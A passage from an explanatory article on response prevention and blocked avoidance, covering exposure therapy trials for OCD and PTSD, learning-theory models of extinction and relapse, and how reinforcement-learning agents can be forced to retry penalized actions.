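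Prolonged exposure is a less direct test of response prevention than ERP. PTSD usually has no single ritual that a therapist can ask the patient to give up, and the patient is partly avoiding a memory. The expected harm also differs, because the traumatic event really happened. A bombing survivor, for example, has to learn that remembering the bombing is safe, even though the bombing itself was dangerous.

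### Starting gently or at full strength

Meyer's patients faced their worst fears at once, but most therapists now begin with something easier. Psychiatric Times' *Exposure Therapy for Anxiety Disorders* describes the usual method, in which the patient and therapist rank situations by how frightening they are and work upwards. Traditionally, the patient moves up only when fear of the current step has subsided.

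There is little direct evidence on whether it is more effective to build up gradually or to start with the most distressing situation. In the first randomized trial of ERP, in 1971, Rachman, Marks and Ray Hodgson treated ten patients with OCD. After relaxation training, some patients faced increasingly difficult situations, after the therapist demonstrated each one. Others started with the most distressing situation, without a demonstration. Both versions worked much better than relaxation, and patients kept their gains for two years. The versions did not differ significantly in effectiveness, though patients preferred the gradual one.

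The trial had so few patients that it could have missed even a large difference. It also varied both the pace and the use of demonstrations, so a benefit from the demonstrations could have hidden a disadvantage of going slowly. The safest conclusion is that both treatments can work.

If full-strength and gradual exposure are about equally effective, therapists should choose the one that more patients will accept. Even a somewhat weaker treatment may be the sensible choice if more people will complete it. In a hypothetical example, if full-strength exposure helps 80% of the patients who complete it but only half are willing to do so, it helps 40% of all patients. If gradual exposure helps 70% of those who complete it and three quarters do, it helps about 53%.

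Eight patients (28%) dropped out of ERP in the 2005 trial, five of them because they disliked the exposure. Dropout is usually lower, averaging 14.7% across the 21 trials with 1,400 participants in *Dropout rates in exposure with response prevention for obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2016). It also seems to depend on the clinic. In the 2005 trial, about half of the ERP patients dropped out in New York, where the staff specialized in medication, compared with 13% in Philadelphia, where they specialized in ERP. The numbers are small, but skilled therapists may make the same exercises much easier to bear.

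Dropout rates don't include people who refuse to start treatment. Before the 2005 trial began, 54 people who might otherwise have been eligible declined to take part because they did not want ERP, and a similar number, 56, declined because they did not want clomipramine.

Critics of flooding and implosion have worried more that the treatments might harm clients than that clients might refuse them. An encyclopedia article from EBSCO cites a 1980 survey in which therapists reported serious side effects in 9 of 3,493 clients, or about one in 400. This rate is somewhat reassuring, but therapists may not hear from clients who got worse and never came back.

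### Patients who agree not to wash

Unlike rats behind a barrier, patients in ERP consent to treatment, help choose the exposures and can leave at any time. Meyer's ward came closest to the animal experiments, because the staff watched patients continuously and could turn off the water, but even there the patients had to cooperate. Therapists later moved the treatment to outpatient clinics. They cannot turn off the water in patients' homes, so they ask patients not to use it for rituals.

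This makes ERP weaker than physical blocking in one respect. Patients can give in and wash, or carry out a ritual that nobody else can see. *Individual, Group, and Multifamily Cognitive-Behavioral Treatments* notes that some compulsions are mental, such as silently repeating a phrase to cancel out a bad thought, and that therapists can use distraction to interrupt them. No barrier could block a mental ritual, so the therapist has to rely on the patient's word that it has stopped.

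Refraining voluntarily may work better in one respect than being blocked, as it did for Pittig and Wong's volunteers. A patient who chooses not to turn on the tap faces no barrier, so she cannot take its removal as a sign that things have changed. This may help explain why ERP has lasting benefits for many patients, whereas many rats went back to the platform as soon as they could.

Patients also have more to gain from stopping their avoidance than volunteers who lose nothing by avoiding. A person who spends most of the day cleaning usually comes to treatment wanting to stop. The response rates therefore come from people willing to try ERP, and would probably be lower if doctors imposed it on everyone with OCD.

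### Whether fear has to fall during a session

Therapists long followed Mowrer's rule that a patient should stay in the feared situation until the fear subsides. The emotional processing theory that Foa and Michael Kozak published in 1986 supported the rule for a different reason. They proposed three signs that exposure is working:

- The patient becomes afraid, which shows that the exposure has brought the fear to mind.
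- The fear declines during the session.
- The fear peaks at a lower level in each new session.

Habituation is psychologists' term for the decline in fear. The rival account, inhibitory learning, comes from research on extinction, and Michelle Craske has been its leading advocate among clinical psychologists. It holds that exposure leaves the old association between the signal and the harm in place and adds a new one that competes with it. On this account, patients learn most when they firmly expect something bad and it doesn't happen, and their fear at the end of the session matters much less.

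A patient might believe that touching a toilet seat will make her ill by the next evening. She touches it and rates her fear at 80 out of 100. A therapist aiming for habituation will have her keep her hand there until the rating drops to, say, 40. A therapist aiming to violate an expectation will first ask her what she thinks will happen, and when. The session can then end while her fear is still at 80, as long as she doesn't wash and notices the next evening that she is well.

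Most of the evidence suggests that fear does not need to fall during a session for treatment to work. Kozak, Foa and a colleague measured fear in 14 patients during two sessions of ERP. Patients whose reported fear fell from one session to the next had fewer symptoms after treatment, but the drop within a session did not predict how well they did. Studies of prolonged exposure have mostly found the same. An earlier study of 50 patients with OCD found a link between the drop within sessions and the outcome, but the drop within sessions seemed to affect the outcome indirectly, through the drop between sessions.

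These are correlations, and patients whose fear fades between sessions may be the ones who would have recovered anyway. In a more informative experiment, Jonathan Grayson and colleagues had 16 patients with washing rituals hold a contaminated object on two days, once while paying attention to it and once while playing a video game. Fear fell equally during the session in both conditions, but patients who had paid attention on the first day were less afraid at the start of the second day than those who had played the game. Two sessions can therefore reduce fear equally while they last but differ in how much of that reduction persists. The result is also a reason to be careful about using distraction to stop mental rituals.

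If fear doesn't have to fall during a session, sessions could be shorter. Agnes van Minnen and Foa compared 60 minutes of imagined exposure with 30 minutes in 92 patients with PTSD. Fear fell further in the longer sessions, but those patients did no better in the end. The researchers had not assigned patients at random, so Nitsa Nacasch and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 39 patients, comparing 40 minutes with 20. Outcomes again did not differ, although a trial of this size could easily have missed a moderate difference.

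Rachman, Craske and two colleagues tested Mowrer's rule more directly in 1986. They allowed some patients with agoraphobia to leave a feared situation when their fear became too strong, and asked others to stay until it had subsided. Both groups improved by about the same amount. Leaving while afraid did not strengthen avoidance, although Mowrer's theory predicts that it would. But the patients who left went back repeatedly, so the result doesn't show that leaving and never returning is harmless.

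Foa and McLean accept that fear need not fall within a session. Their current version of emotional processing theory emphasizes feeling fear during exposure, having one's beliefs contradicted, and feeling less fear at the next session. Foa and Richard McNally had already proposed in 1996 that exposure builds a new memory that competes with the old one. The two accounts are therefore much closer than they used to be.

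That does not mean researchers have shown that ERP works by violating expectations. In a study of 20 patients by Foa and colleagues, those who could name a specific feared disaster improved more than those who couldn't. This fits the idea, since a therapist can't easily disprove a vague feeling that something bad will happen, but the two groups could have differed in other ways. Another study found that changes in patients' general beliefs about responsibility, uncertainty and threat did not explain the later fall in symptoms. It did not measure whether patients still expected the particular disaster their rituals were supposed to prevent.

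The evidence is somewhat better for PTSD. In several studies of prolonged exposure, patients first came to see themselves as less helpless and the world as less dangerous, and their symptoms improved afterwards. But in a study with adolescents, the same happened during client-centred therapy, which relies on supportive conversation. Changing these beliefs may be important for recovery, but exposure may not be the only way to change them.

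The old rule may still be right for some patients. Some people are less afraid of illness or fire than of the fear itself, which they think will keep rising until they lose control. Staying until the fear subsides tests this belief. Foa and McLean suggest that a fall in fear within the session may matter for these patients in particular, but this had not been tested when they wrote.

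## Learning theories of what blocking changes

Blocking reduces fear more reliably than it reduces avoidance, and learning theories differ on why.

### A value that never gets corrected

Suppose a learner can either take a feared action or avoid it. The action used to bring harm, so the learner has a stored value of −10 for it. The harm has since gone, and the action now brings +1. Avoiding is worth 0. Each time the learner takes the action, it moves the stored value, *Q*, a fifth of the way towards the reward it has just received, *r*:

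*Q* := *Q* + 0.2(*r* − *Q*).

If the learner always picks the option with the higher stored value, it will avoid forever. New rewards would let the learning rule correct the error, but avoiding produces none.

Now suppose an experimenter blocks avoidance, so that the learner has to take the action. The stored value rises to −7.8 after one trial, and after *n* trials it is

*Q* = 1 − 11(0.8^*n*).

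After 10 trials, the action's learned value is still slightly negative. On the 11th it rises above zero, and from then on the learner takes the action on its own. A free learner that tries the action by chance once in 100 trials would need about 1,100 trials to get the same experience.

A much more negative memory takes only somewhat longer to correct. A learner starting from −100 needs 21 forced trials, because each trial removes a fifth of the remaining error, however large it is. This may be another reason Baum's rats needed longer blocking after a more severe shock.

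Real learners probably don't try a feared action at a constant rate. In many models, the lower an action's stored value, the less likely the learner is to choose it. When the alternative is worth 0, a common rule gives an action with stored value *Q* a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−*Q*)). The table shows how long a learner using this rule would take, on average, to try the action if the experimenter stopped forcing it.

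| Forced trials so far | Stored value | Average wait for a voluntary try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.0 | 22,000 trials |
| 1 | −7.8 | 2,400 |
| 2 | −6.0 | 420 |
| 3 | −4.6 | 104 |
| 5 | −2.6 | 15 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 2 |

Without forced trials, this learner would need about 25,000 trials to take the action 11 times, and nearly 90% of those would pass before its first try. After three forced trials, it would need only about 170 more. If animals choose in a similar way, the first few blocked trials matter far more than the later ones. That would fit the 1972 experiment in which rats' avoidance fell most steeply within the first minute of blocking, though other theories could also explain that result.

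### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described the same problem outside the study of fear, in people and organisations that learn by repeating what has worked. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards won't sit on a cold one. Learning becomes biased against options that looked bad at first, because people stop choosing them and so don't find out if they underrated them. People do discover when they have overrated an option, because they keep choosing it.

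This bias can arise even if the learner doesn't avoid the option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option's outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.14, and about 59% of such learners end up below zero. This happens because ten new samples dilute a lucky start much more than one dilutes an unlucky start. Denrell proves that a similar bias arises under the updating rule in the earlier example. So a rat that tests the grid occasionally should still tend to be too pessimistic about it, although the bias disappears as the tests add up.

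Under fairly ordinary assumptions, most learners underestimate the option even when they update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Their errors still cancel out on average because a few large overestimates balance many small underestimates.

The bias arises because the learner's opinion determines how much evidence it collects. With blocking, the experimenter instead decides how many harmless tones the rat hears on the grid. On this view, blocking works by changing the animal's sample of experience without changing how it learns from that sample.

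Slower, less precise or less reliable learning also weakens the effect. Denrell and March found that it leaves people readier to try risky and new things, but also more likely to stick with options that really are bad. Forcing has a similar drawback if the action is still harmful. In the example, 11 forced trials at −10 each would add up to a loss of 110.

Whether a test is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose one trial is enough to show whether the harm has gone, the harm would be −10 if it remains, and the learner will have *N* later chances to gain 1 from the action. If *p* is the probability that the harm has gone, a test is worthwhile when *pN* is greater than 10(1 − *p*). With 1,000 later chances, *p* only has to be about 1%. If the harm would be −1,000, *p* has to be above 50%. Avoiding for a long time can therefore be sensible when a mistake would be disastrous. In the simulations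 in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, a separate memory for fear made exploration safer while keeping it efficient, and it worked best when its influence on choices depended on how uncertain the learner was.

### One record of danger and another of what to do

The learner in the example has only one number to correct, so once it has done that, it has no reason to go back to avoiding. But some rats hardly froze after blocking and still returned to the platform, which suggests that animals store more than one thing. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* gives the usual account of exposure therapy, in which fear of the stimulus falls and the tendency to avoid falls with it. Actor-critic models, which come from research on artificial learners, show how one could fall without the other.

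The critic stores a value *V* for each situation, which is strongly negative for a tone that predicts a shock. The actor stores a tendency for each action in that situation. Both learn from the same prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the critic expected:

error = *r* + *V*(next situation) − *V*(present situation).

After each step, the critic adds a fraction of the error to the value of the present situation. In the simplest version, the actor also adds a fraction of the error to the tendency to repeat the action just taken. This example uses one fifth for both fractions.

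1. The rat gets shocks after the tone until the tone's value is −10.
2. It steps onto the platform, where the value is 0. The error is 0 − (−10) = +10, so the tendency to step up rises by 2 and the tone's value rises to −8.
3. The rat keeps stepping up. By the time the tone's value has reached −2, the tendency to step up has risen to 8.

The actor-critic model is close to Mowrer's two-factor theory, with the critic in the role of fear and the actor in the role of the reinforced response. But in Mowrer's theory, the response should weaken once the fear has gone, because it no longer brings relief. In the actor-critic model, an outcome that is exactly as expected produces no error, so the tendency to respond does not change, and a rat can go on stepping up without being afraid.

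Now the experimenter blocks the platform and turns off the shock. The rat stays on the grid and gets no shock, which is better than the −2 it expected. Over repeated trials, the tone's value rises to 0 and the tendency to stay rises by a total of 2. The tendency to step up remains at 8, because the rat has not stepped up. Further blocking changes nothing, because the outcome now matches what the rat expects.

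Blocking has corrected the critic but barely changed the actor, so the rat still steps up on nearly every tone when the barrier is removed. The actor's preference is 8 for stepping up and 2 for staying. Under a choice rule like the one in the table, the rat steps up on 99.8% of tones, compared with 99.97% before blocking.

In the experiments, most rats used the platform much less after blocking, which the model explains only if staying gains more value than it does in this example. Food may account for the difference, because a hungry rat that stays on the grid can press for food, which strengthens staying. The model also implies that a more frightened rat has more to learn from blocking. If the tone's value had started at −6, staying would have gained 6 instead of 2.

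This fits Ball and Gunaydin's suggestion that avoidance without fear is a habit. When fear also survives extinction, they suspect that the animal still overestimates the threat. In the model, the first case would be an uncorrected actor and the second an uncorrected critic, and only the second would warrant more blocking.

### Why avoidance has to cost something

Suppose the barrier has been removed and the rat steps up at every tone. If stepping up carries no penalty, the result is 0, as the rat expected, so nothing changes. The avoidance could continue indefinitely, even though the critic's prediction for the tone is now accurate.

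If the rat misses food worth 1 each time it steps up, the first time produces an error of −1, and the tendency to step up falls by 0.2. But the critic also learns to predict this loss. If the rat keeps stepping up, the tone's value settles at −1, the errors disappear, and the tendency has fallen only from 8 to 7. After that, the rat can learn more only when it happens to stay on the grid and finds this better than expected, which at first would be about once in 150 tones. Some loss is therefore necessary in this model, but a small one may weaken a strong habit very slowly.

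Myers, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model*, built a fuller model of this kind to explain why Wistar Kyoto rats, an inbred strain used to model vulnerability to anxiety, learn to avoid shocks faster than ordinary laboratory rats and take longer to stop. In the task, rats press a lever during a tone to prevent shocks. The simulated rat chooses among 100 possible actions. A shock is worth −4 and a lever press −0.2, for the effort and the lost chance to do something else.

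Changing three settings in the simulation reproduced the difference between the strains. The simulated anxious rats explored less, had a weaker tendency to repeat recent actions regardless of the result, and had a critic that learned a tenth as fast. The critic's learning speed had the most effect on extinction. Doubling the strength of the simulated shock made extinction much slower in the anxious strain but hardly changed it in the ordinary one, and real rats showed a similar pattern.

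The researchers chose the settings to match the behaviour, so the match is weak evidence that the settings are right. They also tested a new prediction. Ordinary rats avoid less on the first few trials of a session than they did at the end of the previous one, while Wistar Kyoto rats show no such drop. The model predicted that this difference would remain if sessions were held daily instead of every other day, and it did in an experiment with eight rats of each strain. This matters for extinction because a rat that often fails to respond at the start of a session gets some evidence, without any barrier, that the shocks have stopped.

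Myers and colleagues used a slightly different learning rule, in which the tendency for an action also shrinks a little each time the rat takes it and nothing surprising happens. At their setting, about 140 uneventful presses would halve the tendency. Under this rule, even avoidance with no drawback for the rat would eventually fade. The claim that avoidance fades only if it has some drawback thus depends on a detail of the learning rule, although avoidance can long outlast fear under both versions.

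The plain model also has trouble explaining why volunteers become more afraid when experimenters take away their button. If the critic has one value for the warning signal, that value should be near zero by then. Fear could return if the signal with a button and the signal without one count as two situations, each with its own value, because the last time volunteers met the signal without a button, a shock followed. But blocking would then teach them only about the situation without a button, which is another reason to expect them to click when the button comes back.

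### What a learner expects

Lovibond's expectancy theory explains the jump in fear more directly, because it ties fear to the expectation of harm. It also predicts that the fear will fade over the following trials, and that people will learn little while they are free to press a button that always prevents the harm. The experiments with volunteers support all of this. Krypotos and colleagues point out that Seligman and Johnston did not say how fear and expectation are related, so their expectancy theory can't explain why blocking makes fear return.

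Lovibond also assumes that the expectations are explicit knowledge, which people can acquire by being told or by watching someone else. The learner in the opening example can't do this, because it can change an action's value only by taking that action. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes a patient, Susie, who avoided coffee shops because she believed everyone who went in was very well dressed and people would mock her. She stood out of sight near one for an hour and wrote down what the customers wore. Most were dressed casually and came to no harm, and she said this alone gave her the courage to start going in. A learner with a model of how the world works can sometimes correct an outdated fear without any forced trials.

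The theory does less well once people or animals can avoid again. It predicts that after successful blocking, the learner should have no reason to respond. People could still click because they suspect the shocks are back or because clicking takes little effort, but with such allowances almost any amount of returning avoidance would fit, which makes the theory hard to test. The platform results are harder for the theory to explain. Rats that had gone through extinction with the platform avoided as much afterwards as rats that had gone through it without the platform, but one group froze almost four times as much as the other. If one expectation of harm controlled both fear and avoidance, the two groups should have differed in both.

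Jan De Houwer and colleagues proposed a variation that may help explain the returning clicks. They suggest that people learn that the warning signal leads to a shock unless they respond. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers learned that one key cancelled the shock after one signal and another key cancelled it after a different signal. The experimenters then paired the first key with shocks. People still expected fewer shocks when they saw the first signal with that key than when they saw the signal alone, so they still treated the key as cancelling the threat even though it now predicted a shock by itself. Later experiments cast doubt on other evidence for the proposal.

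If the proposal is right, blocking does not address patients' belief that the precaution prevents harm, which is an important one. A volunteer with no button to click can learn that the blue lamp is harmless, but gets no evidence on whether clicking used to prevent harm. Krypotos and colleagues conclude that therapists should perhaps spend more effort on this belief and less on whether the feared situation predicts harm.

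### Learning to do something else, or to relax

An older explanation holds that a blocked animal learns another response. The psychologist Robert Bolles argued in 1970 that a frightened animal has only a few natural defences, chiefly fleeing, freezing and fighting. If a closed door prevents a rat from fleeing, it will probably freeze instead. After enough practice, the rat may freeze even when the door is open.

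This competing-response theory explains Page's rats well, since they stopped running but seemed to stay afraid. It also explains why the rats with 20 days of training stayed off their platform when the barrier was in sight, if the new response had become attached to the barrier. But it doesn't explain why long blocking reduces fear. Freezing also cannot have replaced stepping up in the rats that went without a platform, because most of them stopped avoiding but they froze for only 7% of the tone. The theory is easier to defend if the new response can be anything the animal does while blocked, including exploring or pressing for food. That version is much the same as the actor-critic model's account, in which the tendency to stay rises.

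According to relaxation theory, which the American psychologist M. Ray Denny developed, an animal that expects a shock and doesn't get one feels relief and then relaxes. The relaxation gradually becomes associated with the place and the warning signal, and a relaxed animal has no urge to flee. The theory correctly predicts that longer blocking works better, and it explains why the company of other rats might help.

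The main problem for the relaxation theory is that loud noise made blocking more effective in rats, while diazepam made it less effective. The diazepam result might be explained if what rats learn under a drug doesn't carry over once the drug wears off, but that wouldn't explain the effect of noise. Clinical evidence that fear need not fall during a session for treatment to work also counts against the theory. Relaxation may accompany successful blocking in many animals without causing its success.

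### Safe trials filed as a new situation

Latent-cause theories start with how the learner interprets the safe trials, which the other theories mostly leave out. A rat can't see why shocks follow tones. If the shocks stop, it could conclude that the tone has become less dangerous, or that it is now in a different situation and the old danger still exists elsewhere. In the second case, the safe trials give it no reason to revise what it learned about the old danger.

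The second conclusion, that a new cause is at work, is often the more probable one. Suppose the rat at first considers the old cause and a new one equally likely. Under the old cause a shock follows 80% of tones, and under the new one it follows 5%. A tone without a shock is then almost five times as likely under the new cause (95% against 20%). After two such tones the rat is 96% sure that the cause is new. It stops freezing, but its estimate of how often shocks follow tones under the old cause is still close to 80%.

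An experimenter should therefore avoid an abrupt change. If a shock follows the first tone of extinction, the odds are 16 to 1 that the old cause is still active. A later tone without a shock reduces those odds only to about 3.4 to 1, so the rat treats that tone mainly as evidence about the old cause and lowers its estimate of the danger.

Samuel Gershman and colleagues tested this idea in rats. Each rat heard three tones paired with shocks and, a day later, 24 more tones. One group got no shocks on the second day. A second group got shocks with the 1st, 3rd, 6th, 10th and 15th tones, so the shocks gradually became rarer. A third group got as many shocks, but they became more frequent. Fear returned less in the group whose shocks became rarer, both a month later and after the researchers gave the rats two more shocks. It returned much more strongly in the group whose shocks became more frequent,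 although the two schedules differed on only two trials, so the benefit can't have come just from mixing some shocks into extinction.

The result supports the general idea more than it supports any exact model. The model that had inspired the experiment could not reproduce the difference between the two gradual schedules. Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, reproduced it by adding several assumptions. For instance, their simulated rats treat recently active causes as more likely, and between sessions they keep only the most likely explanation of what happened. The researchers adjusted the model's settings to fit the results, and it still predicts only which group will freeze more, not how much. But they also cite other experiments that support the general idea. In people, occasional shocks during extinction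 prevented fear from returning with time, and in rodents, replacing strong shocks with weak ones reduced its return.

Blocking seems likely to make a learner infer a new cause. The shocks stop just as a barrier appears or a button vanishes, which gives the learner a reason to think the situation has changed and an easy way to tell the new situation from the old one. When the barrier is gone, the old situation seems to have returned. This fits the finding that rats with 20 days of training avoided much less when the barrier stood in another corner, where it didn't block the platform. In Song and colleagues' model, a cause that has produced more trials recently is more likely to be active again, which may be why these rats returned to the platform more often than rats with 8 days of training.

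The latent-cause theory explains less well why some rats went back to the platform but hardly froze. If they had concluded that the old danger was back, they should have been afraid. Latent causes seem to explain the return of fear better, and the actor-critic model avoidance without fear. An animal could well use both processes, by sorting its experience into situations and keeping a separate record of danger and action for each.

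### Relapse with time, place and fresh harm

Fear that has faded can return after a delay (spontaneous recovery), a change of surroundings (renewal), or a new aversive event (reinstatement). Any of these would be hard to explain if extinction erased the old learning.

The opening example does predict one kind of relapse. After 30 forced trials, the stored value is 0.99, almost exactly right. If the action then brings −10 just once, the value drops to −1.2 and the learner starts avoiding again. Four more forced trials would make the value positive again, but a learner left to itself would keep avoiding the action, as before. One accident can therefore undo a successful treatment, because the person then stops collecting evidence.

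That explanation doesn't cover reinstatement in the laboratory, where the fresh shocks usually come without the warning signal. An error-correcting rule that updates only the signal's value should leave that value unchanged. In the latent-cause account, the rat takes a shock as a sign that the old cause is active again and responds accordingly. The account also explains recovery with time, because after a long gap the recent safe trials no longer favour the new cause, and both causes are about equally likely again.

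Rajagopal and Polk (2024), in *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse*, explain relapse with time and place differently. In their model, which they based on the brain's fear circuits, a shock builds a strong and lasting association with the tone and a weaker one with the surroundings. Safe trials leave the tone's association as it was. They only link the surroundings to a memory of safety, and this link fades. In simplified form, if *F* is the fear that the tone produces and *S* is the safety learned in that place, the fear after a time *t* is roughly

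*F* − *S*e^(−*kt*),

where *k* is how fast the link fades. If *S* equals *F*, there is no fear at the end of treatment. Once the link has lost half its strength, half the fear is back. In a new place *S* is zero, so all the fear returns at once.

The model implies that pairing the tone with a reward (counterconditioning) should prevent relapse better than omitting the shock. The reward becomes associated with the tone itself, so its effect should last and carry over to other places. This prediction follows almost directly from the assumption that associations with the tone don't fade, so it is only as reliable as that assumption. Older experiments on feeding rats in a feared place offer little support for the prediction, but they measured avoidance, and mostly did so without the delays and changes of place for which the model predicts an advantage.

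These models are easier to apply in a laboratory than in a clinic, because therapists can't make a feared harm such as a house fire happen at a decreasing rate. Therapists usually start with less frightening situations, but this isn't equivalent to Gershman's schedule, which gradually reduced how often harm followed. Some feared harms do happen occasionally in ordinary life, though. A person with social anxiety who starts talking to strangers will sometimes get a rude reply, and under the latent-cause account, a few of these early in treatment might make the later successes more convincing.

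Changing where the exposure happens is more practical. If safety is tied to the place where the patient learned it, practising in several places should leave fewer where the fear can return. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* suggests that some patients learn during therapy but get no benefit outside it because they treat therapy as a special case, much as a rat might treat trials with a barrier.

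More blocking may also help. In Vervliet and Indekeu's second experiment, the volunteers were later told that the button was unavailable again. After this message, only those who had been through the shorter blocking phase rated the blue lamp as more dangerous than before. But both groups had gone back to clicking when they were allowed to. The actor-critic model predicts both results, because extra blocking can keep correcting the value of the situation without changing the tendency to click.

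To change that tendency, the learner must have the chance to avoid and not take it. An experimenter could raise the barrier a little at a time, or leave it beside the platform for a while before taking it away, so that the rat practises staying on the grid in conditions increasingly like the original ones. With people, a therapist can leave the tap running within reach. The best evidence so far that this is worth doing comes from Pittig and Wong's volunteers, who avoided less on the second day if they had practised with the button available.

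## Forcing penalized actions in reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns from rewards and penalties. Its policy, usually a neural network, gives each possible action a probability. Suppose the designers penalized an action during training and have since removed the penalty, but the policy still gives the action a probability of one in a thousand. Much like the rat on the platform, the agent will almost never take the action, so it will almost never learn that the penalty is gone.

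If an agent stores the penalty as an explicit number, its designers can change that number, an option animal experimenters don't have. But a neural network usually spreads what it has learned over many weights that also serve other purposes, so designers generally have to correct it with more training.

### Five ways to force exposure

| Method | What the agent can still do | What it experiences |
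|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | Avoid on most trials | The feared action, now and then |
| Starting inside the avoided region | Leave the region | The region without harm, but not the step of entering it |
| Masking the avoidance action | Choose among the other actions | The feared action, with no chance to avoid |
| Replacing the agent's action | Choose to avoid, without effect | The result of an action it did not choose |
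| Temporary cost for avoiding | Avoid, at a price | The feared action, chosen while avoidance is possible |

Random exploration makes an agent occasionally take actions it would otherwise avoid, but it does not block avoidance. In a common version, the agent picks an action at random on a small share of its steps. If it has three actions and picks at random 10% of the time, it will take a given unwanted action on about one step in 30, which is frequent enough to correct a single feared action. But if crossing a feared region takes five unwanted steps in a row, the agent will cross it by chance about once in 24 million attempts.

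Starting the agent inside the region solves the problem of distance. *Beyond Stationarity* (2023), a mathematical analysis of how policies improve with training, assumes in its proofs that training can start in any state. One of its guarantees also requires a policy that initially gives every action the same probability, which an avoidant agent's policy does not. An agent that starts inside learns only what happens there and gets no practice at entering. This may also be why Page's rats were slow to walk back into the compartment where they had been shocked.

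Masking removes the avoidance action from the agent's options and divides its probability among the others. This is the closest equivalent to the barrier in front of the platform, and here too avoidance can return once the block is removed. Suppose an agent avoids 99.8% of the time and splits the rest equally between the feared action and a useless one. With avoidance masked, it soon learns to choose the feared action 99% of the time. But a simple policy that stores one score per action doesn't change the score for avoidance, because the agent never had the chance to avoid. When the designers remove the mask, the agent still avoids 99.0% of the time.

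*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) reports the more encouraging result that agents trained with a mask still behaved usefully without it. But the mask in that study removed invalid actions, not a well-practised response that had kept the agent from harm.

When action replacement is used for exposure, the agent chooses to avoid and the system carries out the feared action instead. Engineers normally use the method to replace dangerous actions with safe ones. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that designers have to decide which action gets the credit for the result. For exposure, it has to be the action the system carried out. If the credit goes to the action the agent chose, a good result will strengthen avoidance, much as anxious passengers credit the pills in their pocket for a safe flight.

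Of the five methods, only a temporary penalty for avoidance gives the agent regular practice at not avoiding while avoidance is possible. Such practice seemed to help Pittig and Wong's volunteers most.

### How much an agent learns from a forced trial

A value-based agent stores a value for each action, like the learner whose value for a feared action started at −10. After a forced trial, the agent corrects that value by an amount that does not depend on how unlikely it was to choose the action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, makes a similar point about agents whose actions a human sometimes overrides. The updates in Q-learning, a standard value-based method, do not depend on how the actions were chosen, but those in policy-gradient methods do.

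Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities directly. Each action has a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the average rate at which the logit of an action *a* changes as

π(*a*) × *U*(*a*),

where π(*a*) is the action's probability and *U*(*a*), its advantage, is how much better it is than the agent's average result. An action with a probability of 0.001 therefore improves a thousand times more slowly than its advantage alone would imply. In free practice, this is because the agent rarely takes it.

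The standard method assumes that the agent chose its own actions, so updates from forced actions need correcting. The usual correction, importance weighting, multiplies each update by the probability that the agent would have chosen the action, divided by the probability that the training procedure chose it. If the agent would take the action once in a thousand trials and the designers force it every time, the weight is 0.001. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) explains that this weighting recovers, on average, the update that the agent would have made by acting freely. It therefore cancels the benefit of forcing, because the forced agent's small updates over a thousand trials add up to about the one full-sized update that a free agent would make.

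Suppose avoiding is worth 0, the feared action is now worth 1, and the agent takes the feared action with probability 0.001. All four agents below have a learning rate of 0.2. For the policy-gradient agents, the advantage is the reward minus the agent's current average reward.

| Agent | Trials until it would take the action half the time |
|---|---|
| Value-based, forced | 10 |
| Policy-gradient, forced, with the correction | about 2,600 |
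| Policy-gradient, forced, without the correction | 23 |
| Policy-gradient, free, following the average update | about 2,500 |

With the correction, forcing makes progress steadier but no faster. The problem is worse when the agent must take several feared actions in a row, because the weights multiply. Three actions with a probability of 0.001 each give a weight of one in a billion. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that very small or very large weights can make updates vanish or explode, and Cao and colleagues note that the variance of the weighted update typically grows exponentially with the number of steps.

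### Slow learning with full information

Policy-gradient agents can be slow to return to a discarded action even when they are told what it would have earned. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues showed this in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), using a game in which an agent wins by matching its opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. After every round, the agent received feedback on what each choice would have earned. It still adapted slowly because it had given tails a very low probability by the time of the switch. It did much worse when the researchers added a third action that always lost.

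Mei and Osband give an example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which the agent initially chooses with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The agent first shifts towards the second-best action because it starts with a higher probability than the best one. It then needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from that action. So even if forced exposure removes an agent's aversion to an action, the agent may settle on a merely acceptable alternative that it already uses more often.

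Hennes and colleagues proposed one of several remedies, changing one line of the standard method so that an action's probability no longer scales its update. In *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) found a drawback. When the agent learns only about the actions it takes, the revised method has to divide by the action's probability, so a rare action causes a huge and noisy update. Forcing should remove this drawback, because the agent would instead divide by the probability that the designers force the action, which is close to 1.

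A long history of penalties may still slow the revised method. Its simplest form adds up everything an action has earned, so new rewards have to outweigh all the old penalties. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) reports that two closely related methods slowed down significantly when the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors changed abruptly.

Mei and Osband's remedy shrinks the updates from actions that turn out worse than average, especially rare ones. With this change, the agent in the three-action example escaped much faster. They prove that an agent using it can still get stuck when one network handles several situations, as in most practical agents, although it recovered faster than the standard method in a test with images. None of these changes helps an agent that never tries the action and has no other way to learn its value. Such an agent needs both experience of the action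 and a learning rule that makes good use of it.

### Learning fast by imitation

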